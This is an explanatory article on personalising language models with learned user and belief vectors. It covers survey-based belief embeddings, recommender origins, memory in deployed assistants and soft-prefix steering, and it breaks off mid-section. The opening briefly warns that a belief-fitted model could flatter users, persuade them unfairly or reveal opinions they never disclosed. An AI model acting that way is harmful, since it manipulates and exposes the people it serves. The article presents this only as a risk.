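# Personalising language models to individual beliefs with learned user vectors, and the risks

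## Language models, belief systems and user vectors

Personalising a language model means making its output depend on who is using it. One method gives each person a user vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts until the model's output fits data about that person, such as survey answers, past writing or choices between two replies. A user vector trained to predict the person's opinions is a belief vector. One reason to personalise is that assistants are usually trained on the pooled judgements of many people. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that the result suits an "average user" who may not exist. However, a model fitted to someone's beliefs could flatter that person, persuade them unfairly or reveal opinions they never disclosed.

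The method combines machinery from machine learning with an older observation from political science, that opinions come in loose bundles.

### What a language model computes

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply grows one token at a time. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

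P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This formula has no term for the text's author. Soni, Schwartz and colleagues (2023), in *Large Human Language Models*, add a condition, H, for the human context, so each step becomes P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, H).

Suppose Ruth, a retired bus driver, wants the railways in public ownership, thinks immigration is too high and has voted for three different parties. Given the text "The railways should belong to the", a general model spreads its probability over several continuations. With Ruth as H, the model should assign a higher probability to "public". Personalisation methods differ in what H consists of and how it enters the calculation.

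The calculation works on numbers, so it first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the token. Training sets these numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists. If we treat each list as a point in space, "tram" lies near "train". Films and people, such as Ruth, can also have embeddings.

Gradient descent trains a language model by adjusting its weights, which are numbers that start out random. Given a piece of existing text, the model assigns some probability p to the token that actually came next. The loss, −log p, measures the error, and is about 0.7 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The procedure moves each weight a small step in the direction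 that lowers the loss, then repeats this on the next piece of text, many times over.

Engineers can freeze a language model, which keeps its weights fixed during training. Gradients can still be calculated through those weights to determine how to adjust something attached to the model. This makes it possible to train a user's vector on that user's answers without changing the model that other users share. Joint training instead adjusts the user vectors together with other parts of the system, sometimes including the language model.

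### Why one opinion helps to predict another

A vector trained on Ruth's answers to forty survey questions could reproduce those answers. It would help predict her answer to a forty-first question only if her opinions were related to each other in roughly the way other people's are.

The vocabulary for this comes from the American political scientist Philip Converse, who defined a belief system in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964) as "a configuration of ideas and attitudes" held together by constraint, in a passage that Coppock and Green (2022) call widely quoted. At any one moment, constraint is how well an observer could predict a person's other attitudes from one known attitude. In Converse's example, someone who opposes expanding Social Security, the US public pension scheme, is probably a conservative and probably also opposes nationalising industries and steeply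 progressive income taxes. Converse argued that logic accounts for little of this constraint. In his account, a very small number of people combine ideas into belief systems, and others adopt these as packages, learning which ideas go together but often not why.

Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a cross-section of the electorate, on seven questions of domestic and foreign policy. He used a coefficient for which 0 means no association between two answers and 1 means a perfect one. The average between pairs of domestic issues was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 in the public. Between issue positions and party preference, it was 0.39 among the candidates and 0.11 in the public. Some associations also differed in direction. For example, candidates who favoured federal aid to education also tended to favour an active role abroad, while in the public the association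 was weak and slightly negative. The figures are American and more than sixty years old, so the contrast between the groups is a better guide than the exact levels. The contrast matters for language models because people who write at length about politics probably resemble Converse's candidates more than they resemble Ruth. A model that has learned which views go together in their writing may well wrongly infer her view of immigration from her view of railways.

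Even if the averages are weak, each person's opinions could still be well organised in a private way. Converse tested this by interviewing the same people repeatedly, because a real belief system should be stable even if it is private. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side two years later, when ten would have done so by chance. He proposed that some people have fixed opinions and the rest answer at random. If six people in twenty had fixed opinions and the other fourteen guessed, about seven of the guessers would match their earlier answer by chance, making thirteen in total. This model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power, but fitted the others less closely.

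Badly written questions could instead explain the shifting answers. Converse replied that the questions were the ones at issue in real political controversy, and that they worked well for some respondents. This does not fully answer the objection, since a vague question can also make people with settled views look changeable. Whatever the cause, if Ruth's answers shift between interviews, no vector fitted to the first set can reliably predict the second.

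### Three ways to fit a model to Ruth

The simplest way is for Ruth to write a paragraph about herself, which the software places in the prompt ahead of each question. The model's weights don't change. ChatGPT offers this as custom instructions, which OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes as direct guidance from the user on what the assistant should know and how it should respond. Text handles particulars well. Ruth can give her reasons, and add that her view of immigration has nothing to do with her Filipino daughter-in-law. She can also read and correct every word. But the paragraph leaves out anything she didn't think to write, and on those questions the model relies on what its training data associates with retired bus drivers who want public railways.

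With memory, the software writes the description of Ruth instead of Ruth herself. The assistant saves notes from her conversations, or searches her old chats and files, and puts what seems relevant into the prompt, so the model still works from a written description. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) compared putting a whole user profile in the prompt with retrieving the three sentences most relevant to each question, and found similar results. Memory picks up things that Ruth would never think to list, including some that aren't about her. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), an account of Google's Gemini assistant, describes a person who buys heavy-metal concert tickets for a brother and then gets suggestions for more concerts. Ruth can read most of what such a system keeps, though perhaps not all. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details, and that the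 sources listed under a reply may not include every factor that shaped it.

A learned user vector is a list of numbers rather than a set of statements. Training adjusts Ruth's numbers until the model, given them as an extra input, predicts her answers. The vector then enters the model with each new question, often as a soft prefix, which takes the place of the first words of a prompt. It can represent matters of degree and unnamed combinations of views. Because everyone's vectors lie in one space, predictions for Ruth can also draw on data from people who answered as she did. However, the vector is poorly suited to storing facts such as the date of her hip operation, and she cannot read it. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in systems that recommend products, where a vector ranks items well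 but its compression makes a person's lasting preferences hard to tell from noise in their history.

In *Latent Personal Memory*, Das, Amballa and colleagues (2026) compared text and learned numbers on the same tests. For each of the 20 users in PersonaMem, a multiple-choice benchmark built on long chat histories, they trained about 65,000 numbers, arranged in slots, on that user's history. The language model's 8 billion weights stayed frozen. A small network shared by all users turned the slots into a soft prefix suited to each question. A second benchmark, LoCoMo, contains questions about the content of long conversations between two people. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

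| | Whole history in the prompt | Retrieved text | Learned slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaMem, all questions | 53.3 | 44.5 | 48.2 |
| – recalling facts | 46.6 | 52.7 | 35.6 |
| – tracking changed preferences | 73.4 | 54.0 | 66.9 |
| – reasons for a change | 81.8 | 64.9 | 80.8 |
| – suggesting new ideas | 6.5 | 20.4 | 3.2 |
| LoCoMo, all questions | 71.1 | 51.4 | 33.3 |

The slots did better than retrieval on questions about how a preference had developed, but much worse on questions about facts. Putting the whole history in the prompt did best overall at this length, but it needed about 64 times as much working memory for the text being processed. When the histories grew to 128,000 tokens, its accuracy fell 14.5 percent below that of the slots. These results concern everyday preferences, which may behave differently from political or moral opinions, and a matrix of slots can hold far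 more information than one vector. A fixed soft prefix learned for each user scored only 31.2 percent on PersonaMem. Das and colleagues describe their slots as interpretable, but Ruth would still see only columns of numbers.

### From film ratings to speaker vectors

Recommender systems used learned vectors for people well before chatbots could write fluent replies. In the Netflix Prize, a public contest that ran from 2006 to 2009, many entrants predicted film ratings by giving every viewer and every film a vector. The predicted rating is the dot product of the two vectors, with corrections for generous viewers and popular films. The dot product is calculated by multiplying each number in one vector by the matching number in the other and adding up the results. Training adjusts both sets of vectors to fit the known ratings, without anyone having to label films by genre. Viewers who rate alike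 get similar vectors, and the system can then estimate how a viewer would rate a film she has not seen. According to Tan and colleagues, vectors of this kind are still the dominant choice in recommendation.

*A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to dialogue. Models trained on millions of Twitter exchanges contradicted themselves. One gave its home as Los Angeles, Madrid and England in reply to three near-identical questions, because each reply was the most likely one across everyone in the data. Li and colleagues therefore gave each of 74,003 Twitter users a vector. At every step of a reply, the network combined its state from the previous step, the current word's embedding and the speaker's vector. Joint training adjusted the speaker vectors and word embeddings to reduce the same prediction error, and *Neural Approaches to Conversational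 AI* (2018) explains that the two work in much the same way. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, fell from 47.2 to 42.2.

The vectors also helped the model infer things a speaker hadn't said. Suppose two speakers both sound British, but only one mentions living in the UK. Their vectors are close together, so the model becomes more likely to predict that the other lives there too. In the same way, a model could guess Ruth's opinion on a question nobody has asked her, based on the answers of people who resemble her.

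These vectors represented the speaker the model imitates, whereas an assistant fitted to Ruth has to adapt to her as the listener. Li and colleagues also took a step in that direction with a second model, which combined the speaker's vector vᵢ with the listener's vector vⱼ as tanh(W₁vᵢ + W₂vⱼ), where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. They trained it on scripts for 13 television characters, including Ross in *Friends*, who talks differently to his sister than to Rachel.

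Soni and colleagues note in their review of later work that learning a separate vector for every author makes the number of weights grow with the number of authors. A new author also has no vector until someone trains one. Some later systems avoid this with an encoder, a network that computes the vector directly from a person's past writing.

### What deployed assistants use

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all adopted memory that persists between conversations. The companies describe this memory as text. ChatGPT gained saved memories in April 2024, and since April 2025 a background process has also synthesised a memory from past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a more capable version in June 2026, with a written summary that users can review and correct.

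Gemini can search a user's Gmail, photos and other connected apps and select pieces to fit into the prompt, a step Venkatachary calls context packing. Google also lists custom instructions and past chats as inputs. Gemini uses embeddings to find relevant items, but none of them is trained to represent Ruth. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes a list of short files that the user can read, edit or delete. By default, Claude does not store political or religious beliefs there, so it would leave out Ruth's view of immigration unless she changed the setting.

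None of these accounts mentions a vector trained on an individual user. Companies do not publish everything about their systems, so some may use such vectors, but learned user vectors that steer what a language model writes are documented only in research.

Other products already use user vectors commercially on a very large scale. *Query as Anchor* (2026) reports that the payments company Alipay recomputes embeddings for hundreds of millions of users every day. In a two-week live test, Alipay used the embeddings to choose when to contact people about a cash-reserve product, and the rate at which people drew on the credit rose by 12.5 percent. *From Sessions to Serving* (2026) reports that a recommender with learned user embeddings outperformed a system of fixed rules in a test on the website of the design-software company Autodesk. Alipay's daily refresh runs on about a hundred graphics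 processors, so the cost of keeping a vector for every user is unlikely to be what stops assistants from using them.

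## Learning a belief vector from survey answers

Opinion surveys have many gaps because respondents skip questions and organisers drop topics to make room for new ones. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, used belief vectors to fill these gaps in the General Social Survey, which has asked samples of Americans about their opinions and habits since 1972. They trained a vector for each of the 68,846 people who took part up to 2021. They tested the vectors by hiding some answers and predicting them from the rest.

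The 2023 version of the paper calls this vector a "belief embedding", and the latest revision calls it a "respondent embedding". The newer name fits the data better because the revision's 3,699 questions include 993 about behaviour and 185 about facts or knowledge, as well as 2,521 that ask for opinions. Training encodes in a person's vector whatever helps predict their answers, which may include habits such as how often they go to the theatre.

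Kim and Lee reduced every answer to 1 or 0. "Yes", "agree" and "strongly agree" became 1, while "no", "disagree" and "neither agree nor disagree" became 0. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but it removes the difference between mild and strong agreement and counts people with no view as opponents.

### One training step by hand

The simplest way to learn such vectors is matrix factorisation, which works like the film-rating systems of the Netflix Prize, with survey questions in place of films. The prediction again comes from the dot product of two vectors. A dot product can be any number, so a function called the sigmoid turns it into a probability:

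σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A score of 0 becomes 0.5, large positive scores approach 1 and large negative scores approach 0.

Suppose the model has been given Ruth's answer about the railways but not her view of immigration, and her vector is (0.8, −0.4). The statement "Immigration has been good for the country" has the vector (1, 0.5). Real vectors have more than two numbers, but the calculation is the same. Ruth's score is 0.8 × 1 + (−0.4) × 0.5 = 0.6, so her predicted probability of agreeing is σ(0.6) = 0.646.

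Ruth disagrees. The model had given that answer a probability of only 0.354, so the loss is −log 0.354, or 1.04. The slope of the loss for each of Ruth's numbers is the predicted chance minus the actual answer (here 0), multiplied by the matching number in the statement's vector. That makes 0.646 for her first number and 0.323 for her second. With a step size of 0.5, each number moves by half its slope, in the direction that lowers the loss:

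- First number: 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.646 = 0.477
- Second number: −0.4 − 0.5 × 0.323 = −0.561

The new vector lowers Ruth's predicted chance of agreeing to 0.549 and the loss to 0.80. It can also change her predicted answers to other statements, including ones she has never answered. The table adds two of these.

| Statement | Vector | Chance of agreeing, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration has been good for the country | (1, 0.5) | 0.646 | 0.549 |
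| Employers should be free to recruit abroad | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.646 | 0.565 |
| There is a life after death | (−0.5, 1) | 0.310 | 0.310 |

The dot product of two statements' vectors determines how far an answer to one shifts the prediction for the other. For immigration and recruitment it is 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.05, so the two predictions fall together. For immigration and life after death it is 0, so an answer about immigration doesn't change the prediction for life after death. The model uses the dot product to represent what Converse called constraint, the degree to which one attitude predicts another.

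So far only Ruth's vector has moved. In joint training, the statement's vector moves in the same step, by the same rule with the roles reversed. It goes from (1, 0.5) to (0.742, 0.629), and Ruth's chance of agreeing drops to 0.500 instead of 0.549. Changing the statement's vector also slightly changes the prediction for everyone else on that statement. After many passes through everyone's answers, statements that the same people agree with have similar vectors.

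Kim and Lee used a slightly different version of matrix factorisation as a benchmark. It has no sigmoid and minimises the squared difference between the dot product and the person's answer, 0 or 1. It solves for all the people's vectors with the questions' vectors fixed, then for the questions' vectors with the people's vectors fixed, and repeats this 15 times. One answer still changes the predictions for others in the same way.

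### Adding the wording and the year

Matrix factorisation learns a question's vector only from answers to that question, so it has no usable vector for a question nobody has answered. It also uses the same vector for a question in 1975 and in 2015, even if the issue has changed completely. Kim and Lee's main model addresses both problems by combining three 50-number vectors, one each for the question, the person and the period.

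The question's vector comes from its wording. The software feeds the question to Alpaca-7B, an openly available language model with 7 billion weights, and takes the 4,096 numbers the model computes at the last token. The model processes text from left to right, so only the last token's numbers can reflect the whole question. A small trainable layer, called a projection, then compresses these 4,096 numbers to 50. Training adjusts this layer to fit the answers, so questions can end up close together without sharing many words. For example, the question on whether same-sex relations are wrong lies close to one about legalising marijuana.

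The person's vector starts as 50 random numbers, and so does the vector for each of the survey's 33 rounds. The main model does not use age, race or income. In the 2023 version, adding demographic information made no significant difference, presumably because people's answers already reflect most of it.

The software joins the three vectors end to end into one list of 150 numbers, x₀. The next part of the network has to multiply entries of this list together. If it merely added a contribution from the question to one from the person, then anyone more likely than Ruth to agree with one statement would be more likely than her to agree with every statement. The multiplication happens in cross layers, each of which computes

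xₗ₊₁ = x₀ ⊙ (Wₗxₗ + bₗ) + xₗ

xₗ is the list that enters the layer and xₗ₊₁ is the list that leaves it. Wₗ is a 150 × 150 grid of learned weights, bₗ is a list of 150 learned constants, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The layer makes 150 weighted sums of the incoming numbers, multiplies each sum by the matching entry of the original list, and then adds the incoming list to preserve its information.

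The effect is easier to see if each of the three vectors is a single number: s for the question, r for the respondent and t for the time. The first entry leaving the first layer is then

s × (w₁s + w₂r + w₃t + c) + s

When multiplied out, this entry contains s × r, which lets the effect of a question depend on the person, and s × t, which lets it depend on the year. Another entry contains r × t. When the second layer multiplies a sum that includes r × t by s, it produces an s × r × t term.

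Kim and Lee illustrate this three-way product with vaccine mandates. Conservative views may affect the answer much more during a pandemic than before it, so the prediction has to depend on the question, the person and the year together. In practice, the individual numbers rarely have a meaning as clear as "conservative" or "pandemic".

Three cross layers can multiply up to four numbers together. Three ordinary layers follow, and the last step produces one score, which the sigmoid turns into the probability of a positive answer. Training uses the same kind of loss as in Ruth's example. One run takes about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, which costs $6 or $7 to rent for that time.

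### Which parts the training changes

Alpaca stays frozen and does not itself adapt to each person, although the 2023 version describes the method as fine-tuning and calls the results "personalized LLMs" (large language models). Joint training adjusts the person and period vectors, the projection, the cross layers and the ordinary layers. The person vectors contain about 3.4 million numbers (68,846 × 50), roughly nine-tenths of the trained parameters.

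The language model, Alpaca, processes only the question, so its output for a given question is the same for everyone. The cross layers then combine that output with Ruth's vector to produce a single probability. The system can therefore estimate whether Ruth would favour a carbon tax, but it cannot write about carbon taxes for her or in her voice.

Freezing the language model seems to have done little harm to the predictions. In a small experiment over 200,000 answers, Kim and Lee also trained a compact set of weights added to Alpaca, and the quality of the predictions hardly changed. They note that a larger budget or another procedure might give a different result.

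### Where the design came from

The architecture comes from work on toxic comments online. People disagree about what counts as toxic, but software that flags such comments usually learns one label for each, often the majority's. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) instead predicted how each rater would judge a comment. A website could then choose a "jury" of, say, six women and six men, and use the verdict the system predicted for them. When moderators of online communities designed their own juries, 14 percent of the classifications changed.

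The data came from 17,280 people who rated 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with five people rating each comment. If we count any rating of 1 or more as toxic, raters disagreed 35.9 percent of the time. Gordon and colleagues gave each rater a vector of 32 numbers, and also used vectors for groups defined by characteristics such as gender, race and political affiliation. BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets, processed the text of each comment. They combined the vectors with a Deep & Cross Network, the network with cross layers described above, which engineers had developed to recommend products and content.

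Kim and Lee replaced jury learning's comments with survey questions and its group vectors with period vectors. They also changed which parts are trained together. In jury learning, Gordon and colleagues trained the language model along with the other parts for the first two passes through the data. They then froze it and trained the other parts for eight more passes, because models like BERTweet soon start to fit quirks of the training examples.

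The test used 5,000 comments that were not in the training data. Error was the average distance between the predicted and actual rating on the five-point scale.

| Prediction for each person based on | Average error |
|---|---|
| The comment alone | 0.90 |
| The comment and the rater's groups | 0.81 |
| The comment, the groups and the rater's own vector | 0.61 |

The individual vectors therefore reduced the error by 0.20, about twice as much as the group information did. However, some of this gain may have little to do with beliefs, because a rater who gives everything a high score is easy to model without knowing what offends her. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each rater made individual predictions far more accurate.

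The errors partly cancel when the system averages its predictions over a jury. For 550 groups of ten people who had rated the same comment, the predicted average was off by 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the model that used only the comment.

### Predicting three kinds of missing answer

A survey answer can be missing because one person skipped the question, because the organisers left it out that year, or because no one has ever asked it. Kim and Lee simulated each case by removing answers from the training data and predicting them. To simulate skipped questions, they removed a random tenth of all individual answers. To simulate questions left out for a year, a case they call retrodiction, they removed everyone's answers to about a tenth of that year's questions. To simulate questions never asked, they removed about a tenth of the questions from every year. They repeated each test ten times,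 removing a different tenth each time.

They measured the results by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two people agree with a statement and two disagree. The model gives the two who agree scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and the two who disagree scores of 0.7 and 0.2. If we pair each person who agrees with each person who disagrees, the one who agrees has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

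The table gives the AUCs from the latest revision. GPT-J and RoBERTa-large are language models that Kim and Lee tried in place of Alpaca. MICE is a standard statistical method that predicts each missing answer from the answers most closely correlated with it.

| Method | Skipped by one person | Not asked that year | Never asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors with Alpaca-7B | 0.868 | 0.862 | 0.701 |
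| Vectors with GPT-J | 0.866 | 0.861 | 0.661 |
| Vectors with RoBERTa-large | 0.860 | 0.854 | 0.573 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.856 | 0.807 | – |
| MICE | 0.780 | 0.727 | – |

The language model adds very little when predicting skipped answers. Matrix factorisation, which ignores the wording of the questions, scores within 0.012 of it and gets slightly more answers right (78.4 percent against 78.3). When thousands of people have answered a question in the same year, matrix factorisation can learn from their answers what the question has in common with others.

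The advantage is larger for a question missing from a whole year, but its exact size is uncertain because another comparison in the revision's appendix gives 0.829 for Alpaca and 0.728 for matrix factorisation instead of 0.862 and 0.807. The wording of the questions alone does not explain Alpaca's advantage. When Kim and Lee gave matrix factorisation information about the question text, its AUC did not improve, so the period vectors and the cross layers probably matter as well.

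*Semantic Embedding and Synthetic Augmentation for Longitudinal Survey Prediction (Student Abstract)* (Rezvani, Hyk and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in repeated surveys of the same people. It adapts the method to 15 rounds of questions about flu and COVID-19 vaccination, which 2,200 Americans answered between 2016 and 2024. The questions' vectors came from one of OpenAI's text-embedding models. When a tenth of the answers were missing at random, the AUC was 0.918 with the wording of the questions and 0.913 without it. When questions were missing from whole rounds, the AUC was 0.851 with the wording and 0.650 without it.

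These are the network's best scores on the test data, and reporting the best scores tends to overstate a model's performance. The benefit also nearly disappeared when 90 percent of the data was missing. Even so, the result supports the view that wording helps most when a survey changes its questions, as these surveys did when they moved from seasonal flu to the pandemic.

For questions never asked, the model has only the wording to go on, and the AUC falls to 0.701. RoBERTa-large, a much smaller language model than the other two, does little better than guessing, so a newer and larger model might improve on Alpaca. But 0.701 may be optimistic for an entirely new topic, because the survey contains many similar questions, such as two almost identical statements on same-sex marriage. Removing one at random often leaves the other in the training data. Kim and Lee accept that their test provides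 little evidence about subjects the survey didn't cover, such as attitudes to K-pop, and they warn against using the predictions for high-stakes decisions.

Closely correlated questions in the training data could also make the other results look better than they are. Kim and Lee checked this for one question, on whether same-sex couples have the right to marry. When they removed the questions most closely correlated with it from the training data, the AUC for years when the question was missing fell only slightly.

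People also do not skip questions at random. In further simulations, Kim and Lee made the chance of a missing answer depend on the person's other answers, or on characteristics such as age and income that the model did not use. The AUC fell from 0.868 to 0.817 in the first case and 0.824 in the second, but was still higher than for matrix factorisation and MICE. These simulations did not use real refusals, which may follow other patterns.

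### From individual predictions to national opinion

Kim and Lee's original purpose was to track public opinion, so they also averaged the individual predictions, weighting them to correct for groups the sample over- or under-represents. The averages were within three percentage points of the survey's own figures for 74 percent of the questions with skipped answers, 51 percent of those missing from a year, and 11 percent of those never asked. A predictor can rank people reasonably well and still be wrong about how many of them agree.

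Until the early 1990s, the survey included a question about busing, the policy of taking Black and white children to schools in each other's districts to reduce segregation. The model predicted that opposition would stay roughly stable, and when Gallup asked a closely matched question in 2019, the result was very near the prediction for that year.

National averages can sometimes be estimated without belief vectors. A straight line fitted to a question's results from other years did about as well overall as Kim and Lee's model, with an average error of 3.4 percentage points against the model's 3.8. When results from only one other year were available, the model did better, with an error of 5.1 points against 5.9 for the straight line.

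Accurate predictions can still be poor substitutes for missing data. Researchers who fill in a data set need to know how uncertain each filled-in value is, or they will be too confident in their results. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates more than 5 million filled-in answers from four American surveys and concludes that common measures of how well a model predicts are poor guides to the quality of such data. The paper covers survey simulation with language models in general, but the concern applies here too, since Kim and Lee's model understates how much people differ within most demographic groups.

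### What the person's vector contributes

Some of the 0.86 AUC comes from predicting which answers are popular, so the score does not show that the model predicts each person's beliefs well. Almost everyone agrees with some statements and almost no one agrees with others, so a model could rank many answers correctly from popularity alone.

To get an idea of how much each type of vector adds, Kim and Lee took the model trained for questions missing from a year's survey, randomly shuffled one type of vector and left the others in place.

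| Vectors shuffled | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.857 |
| Period | 0.849 |
| Person | 0.720 |
| Question | 0.509 |

The predictions are almost worthless when the model is given the wrong question. When it is given a stranger's vector, the AUC is still 0.720, probably because the model can use the popularity of each answer. The AUC is 0.137 higher with the right vector, which is a rough measure of what the person's own vector contributes. This may be an overestimate, because a stranger's vector replaces information about Ruth with false information. A model trained without any person vectors could therefore score above 0.720.

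An alternative to training a vector is to describe the person to a general chatbot. Kim and Lee tried this on the 2018 survey with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. The prompt contained 15 personal characteristics, including party, income and religion. Some versions added ten of the respondent's answers, either chosen at random or those most closely correlated with the answer to predict. The table shows the percentage of answers that each model predicted correctly.

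| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Personal characteristics | 63.8 | 65.5 |
| The same, plus ten random answers | 64.4 | 65.6 |
| The same, plus the ten most correlated answers | 70.3 | 70.1 |

The vector model got 78.7 percent right for skipped answers, 72.3 percent for questions missing that year and 67.2 percent for questions never asked. The first figure is well above the chatbots' scores, but the comparison is uneven because the vector model had trained on tens of thousands of respondents and could use all of a person's other answers, whereas the chatbots saw ten at most. For a question never asked, no one can know which answers correlate most with it, so the fair comparison is between the vector model's 67.2 percent and about 65.6 percent for a chatbot. A current chatbot might well close that small gap.

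Ten well-chosen answers raised the chatbots' accuracy by about five points or more, while ten random answers barely helped. If Ruth tells an assistant ten things about herself, how well it can predict her view of immigration depends heavily on which ten she tells it.

A trained vector also needs enough answers. In the 2023 version, Kim and Lee reported an AUC of 0.77 from 10 questions and 0.83 from 100, with little gain beyond that. The latest revision reports 0.83 from 50 questions and 0.88 from 200. Kim and Lee suggest that pollsters with twenty questions and a thousand respondents could ask each person only ten and have the model predict the other ten answers. It would be harder for an assistant to get Ruth to answer fifty questions, so it would have to rely on what she says in conversation, which is a different kind of evidence from the survey answers used in these tests.

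Some opinions are much easier to predict than others. Kim and Lee calculated the AUC separately for each question missing from a year. It was 0.941 for whether a woman who cannot afford more children should be able to have an abortion, but 0.523, close to guessing, for trust in the news media, even though both questions divide liberals from conservatives. The model also predicted some religious attitudes well, although they had little connection with political ideology. Across all questions, the strength of a question's link to ideology correlated only modestly with how well the model predicted its answers (0.225). The vector therefore seems to represent more than a left-right position. The model's predictions were less accurate for poorer, less educated and Black respondents.

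The model can also make mistakes because of a statement's wording. For "I consider myself pro-choice", the AUC was 0.797. For "I consider myself pro-life", it was 0.388, which is worse than guessing, so the model usually ranked people who reject the label above people who accept it. The two statements are worded almost identically but attract opposite groups, and question vectors that depend on wording may be too close together. The model can then predict the wrong answer even when the person's vector is accurate.

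## Making a language model write from a user vector

In Kim and Lee's system, Ruth's vector never reaches the language model. To change what the model writes, the vector has to affect the calculation that produces each token.

In *Personality Latents*, Cho and Cheong (2026) gave each person a vector of 128 numbers, learned from that person's own writing, and used it to steer Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a frozen language model with 3 billion weights. These are user vectors but not belief vectors, because the training never singled out opinions and Cho and Cheong tested whether the model's answers matched the person's personality.

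### From 128 numbers to a soft prefix

A language model converts each token of a prompt into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and from then on works only with these lists. Software can therefore insert lists that correspond to no word. A soft prefix is a short sequence of such lists at the front of the prompt. When the model processes a token, it uses attention to draw on earlier positions, so the prefix can influence every word of the reply.

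In Cho and Cheong's system, a small network called an adapter turns a person's vector, z, into 24 prefix vectors, each as long as a token's embedding:

g(z) = reshape(W₂ σ(LN(W₁z)))

W₁ and W₂ are grids of learned weights. W₁ makes weighted sums of the person's 128 numbers, and LN (layer normalisation) rescales the results to a standard range. σ keeps large positive values and flattens negative ones, which lets the adapter do more than add and multiply by constants. W₂ then produces one long list, which "reshape" cuts into 24 pieces. Everyone shares the same adapter, so Ruth's prefix differs from a stranger's only because their 128 numbers differ.

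Cho and Cheong compare the prefix to a system prompt (the standing instructions an assistant receives before a conversation) written in vectors instead of words. Training can adjust this soft prefix by tiny amounts in whatever direction improves the predictions, whereas words can only be changed in discrete steps.

### Training the vectors

Cho and Cheong first tried using an encoder to produce each vector from the person's posts. The encoder did no better than principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing data, and changing its design didn't help. It was also hard to tell whether 128 numbers couldn't represent a person or the encoder had failed to find the right ones.

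They therefore gave each person in the training data a free vector, which starts as random numbers and which gradient descent adjusts directly. The vector can take any value, so the limits of an encoder no longer matter for these people. Training adjusts the vectors, the adapter and a new encoder together to reduce a loss with four terms:

L = L_rec + L_margin + L_amort + 0.01 × L_norm

The reconstruction term, L_rec, is the usual −log p for the tokens of a person's real posts, calculated with that person's prefix. The gradient passes back through the frozen model and the adapter to the person's 128 numbers. Each post appears in the chat format that the finished system will use, so the prefix occupies the same position in training as in later use.

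Reconstruction alone has an easy way out. A single prefix that made the model sound like an average forum user would lower the loss for a great many people. The adapter could learn to produce that prefix whatever vector it received, and the vectors would then have no effect. The margin term prevents this by comparing the author's vector with the vector of another person from the same batch:

L_margin = max(0, 0.15 − loss with the other person's vector + loss with the author's vector)

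Suppose one of Ruth's posts has a loss of 3.10 with her own vector and 3.15 with the vector of a stranger, Colin. Her vector is better by only 0.05, so the term adds 0.10. If the adapter ignored the vectors, the two losses would be equal and the term would add the full 0.15. The term falls to zero once Ruth's vector is better by at least 0.15. Training could also bring it to zero by making Colin's vector worse at predicting Ruth's post without improving hers, which is one reason to keep the reconstruction term as well.

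The norm term, L_norm, is the sum of the squares of the person's 128 numbers. Without it, free vectors can drift into regions the adapter was not trained on, and the model's writing gets worse. The term pulls them slightly towards zero. The remaining term, L_amort, trains the encoder used for people who join later.

The training data came from about 9,500 people. Each of the 30,000 training steps used two texts from each of 16 people, so each person came up about 50 times on average. To compensate for so few updates, Cho and Cheong used a step size about 30 times larger for the free vectors than for the adapter and encoder. Training took about 17 hours on one graphics processor.

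### Adding a new person

If Ruth wasn't in the training data, she has no free vector, so the encoder computes a vector from her posts in a single pass. A frozen network called LUAR, which captures an author's writing style, turns each post into 512 numbers. The encoder then uses attention to weight up to 32 posts and combine them into one vector, regardless of their order.

During training, L_amort measures the squared distance between the encoder's output and the person's free vector. Its gradient changes only the encoder. If it also changed the free vectors, they would shift towards values the encoder could predict more easily, and the encoder's limits would again constrain them.

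The software can then refine the encoder's estimate with 60 more steps of gradient descent on Ruth's own posts, changing only her 128 numbers and keeping the adapter and the language model fixed. This takes about 30 seconds and happens once. The software stores the result and reuses it for every reply.

Refinement changes the vectors substantially. The cosine similarity between the encoder's estimate and the refined version averaged 0.635, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

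### Testing the answers

Cho and Cheong tested the system on 360 people whose writing they had kept out of training, 120 from each of three collections. One contains forum users who state their type on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people into 16 types along four either-or axes, such as introvert or extravert. The other two, Essays and PANDORA, use the Big Five, five trait scales with stronger scientific support. Essays pairs people's essays with their questionnaire results, and PANDORA pairs Reddit users' posts with test scores they had posted. Cho and Cheong trained the vectors without any of these labels.

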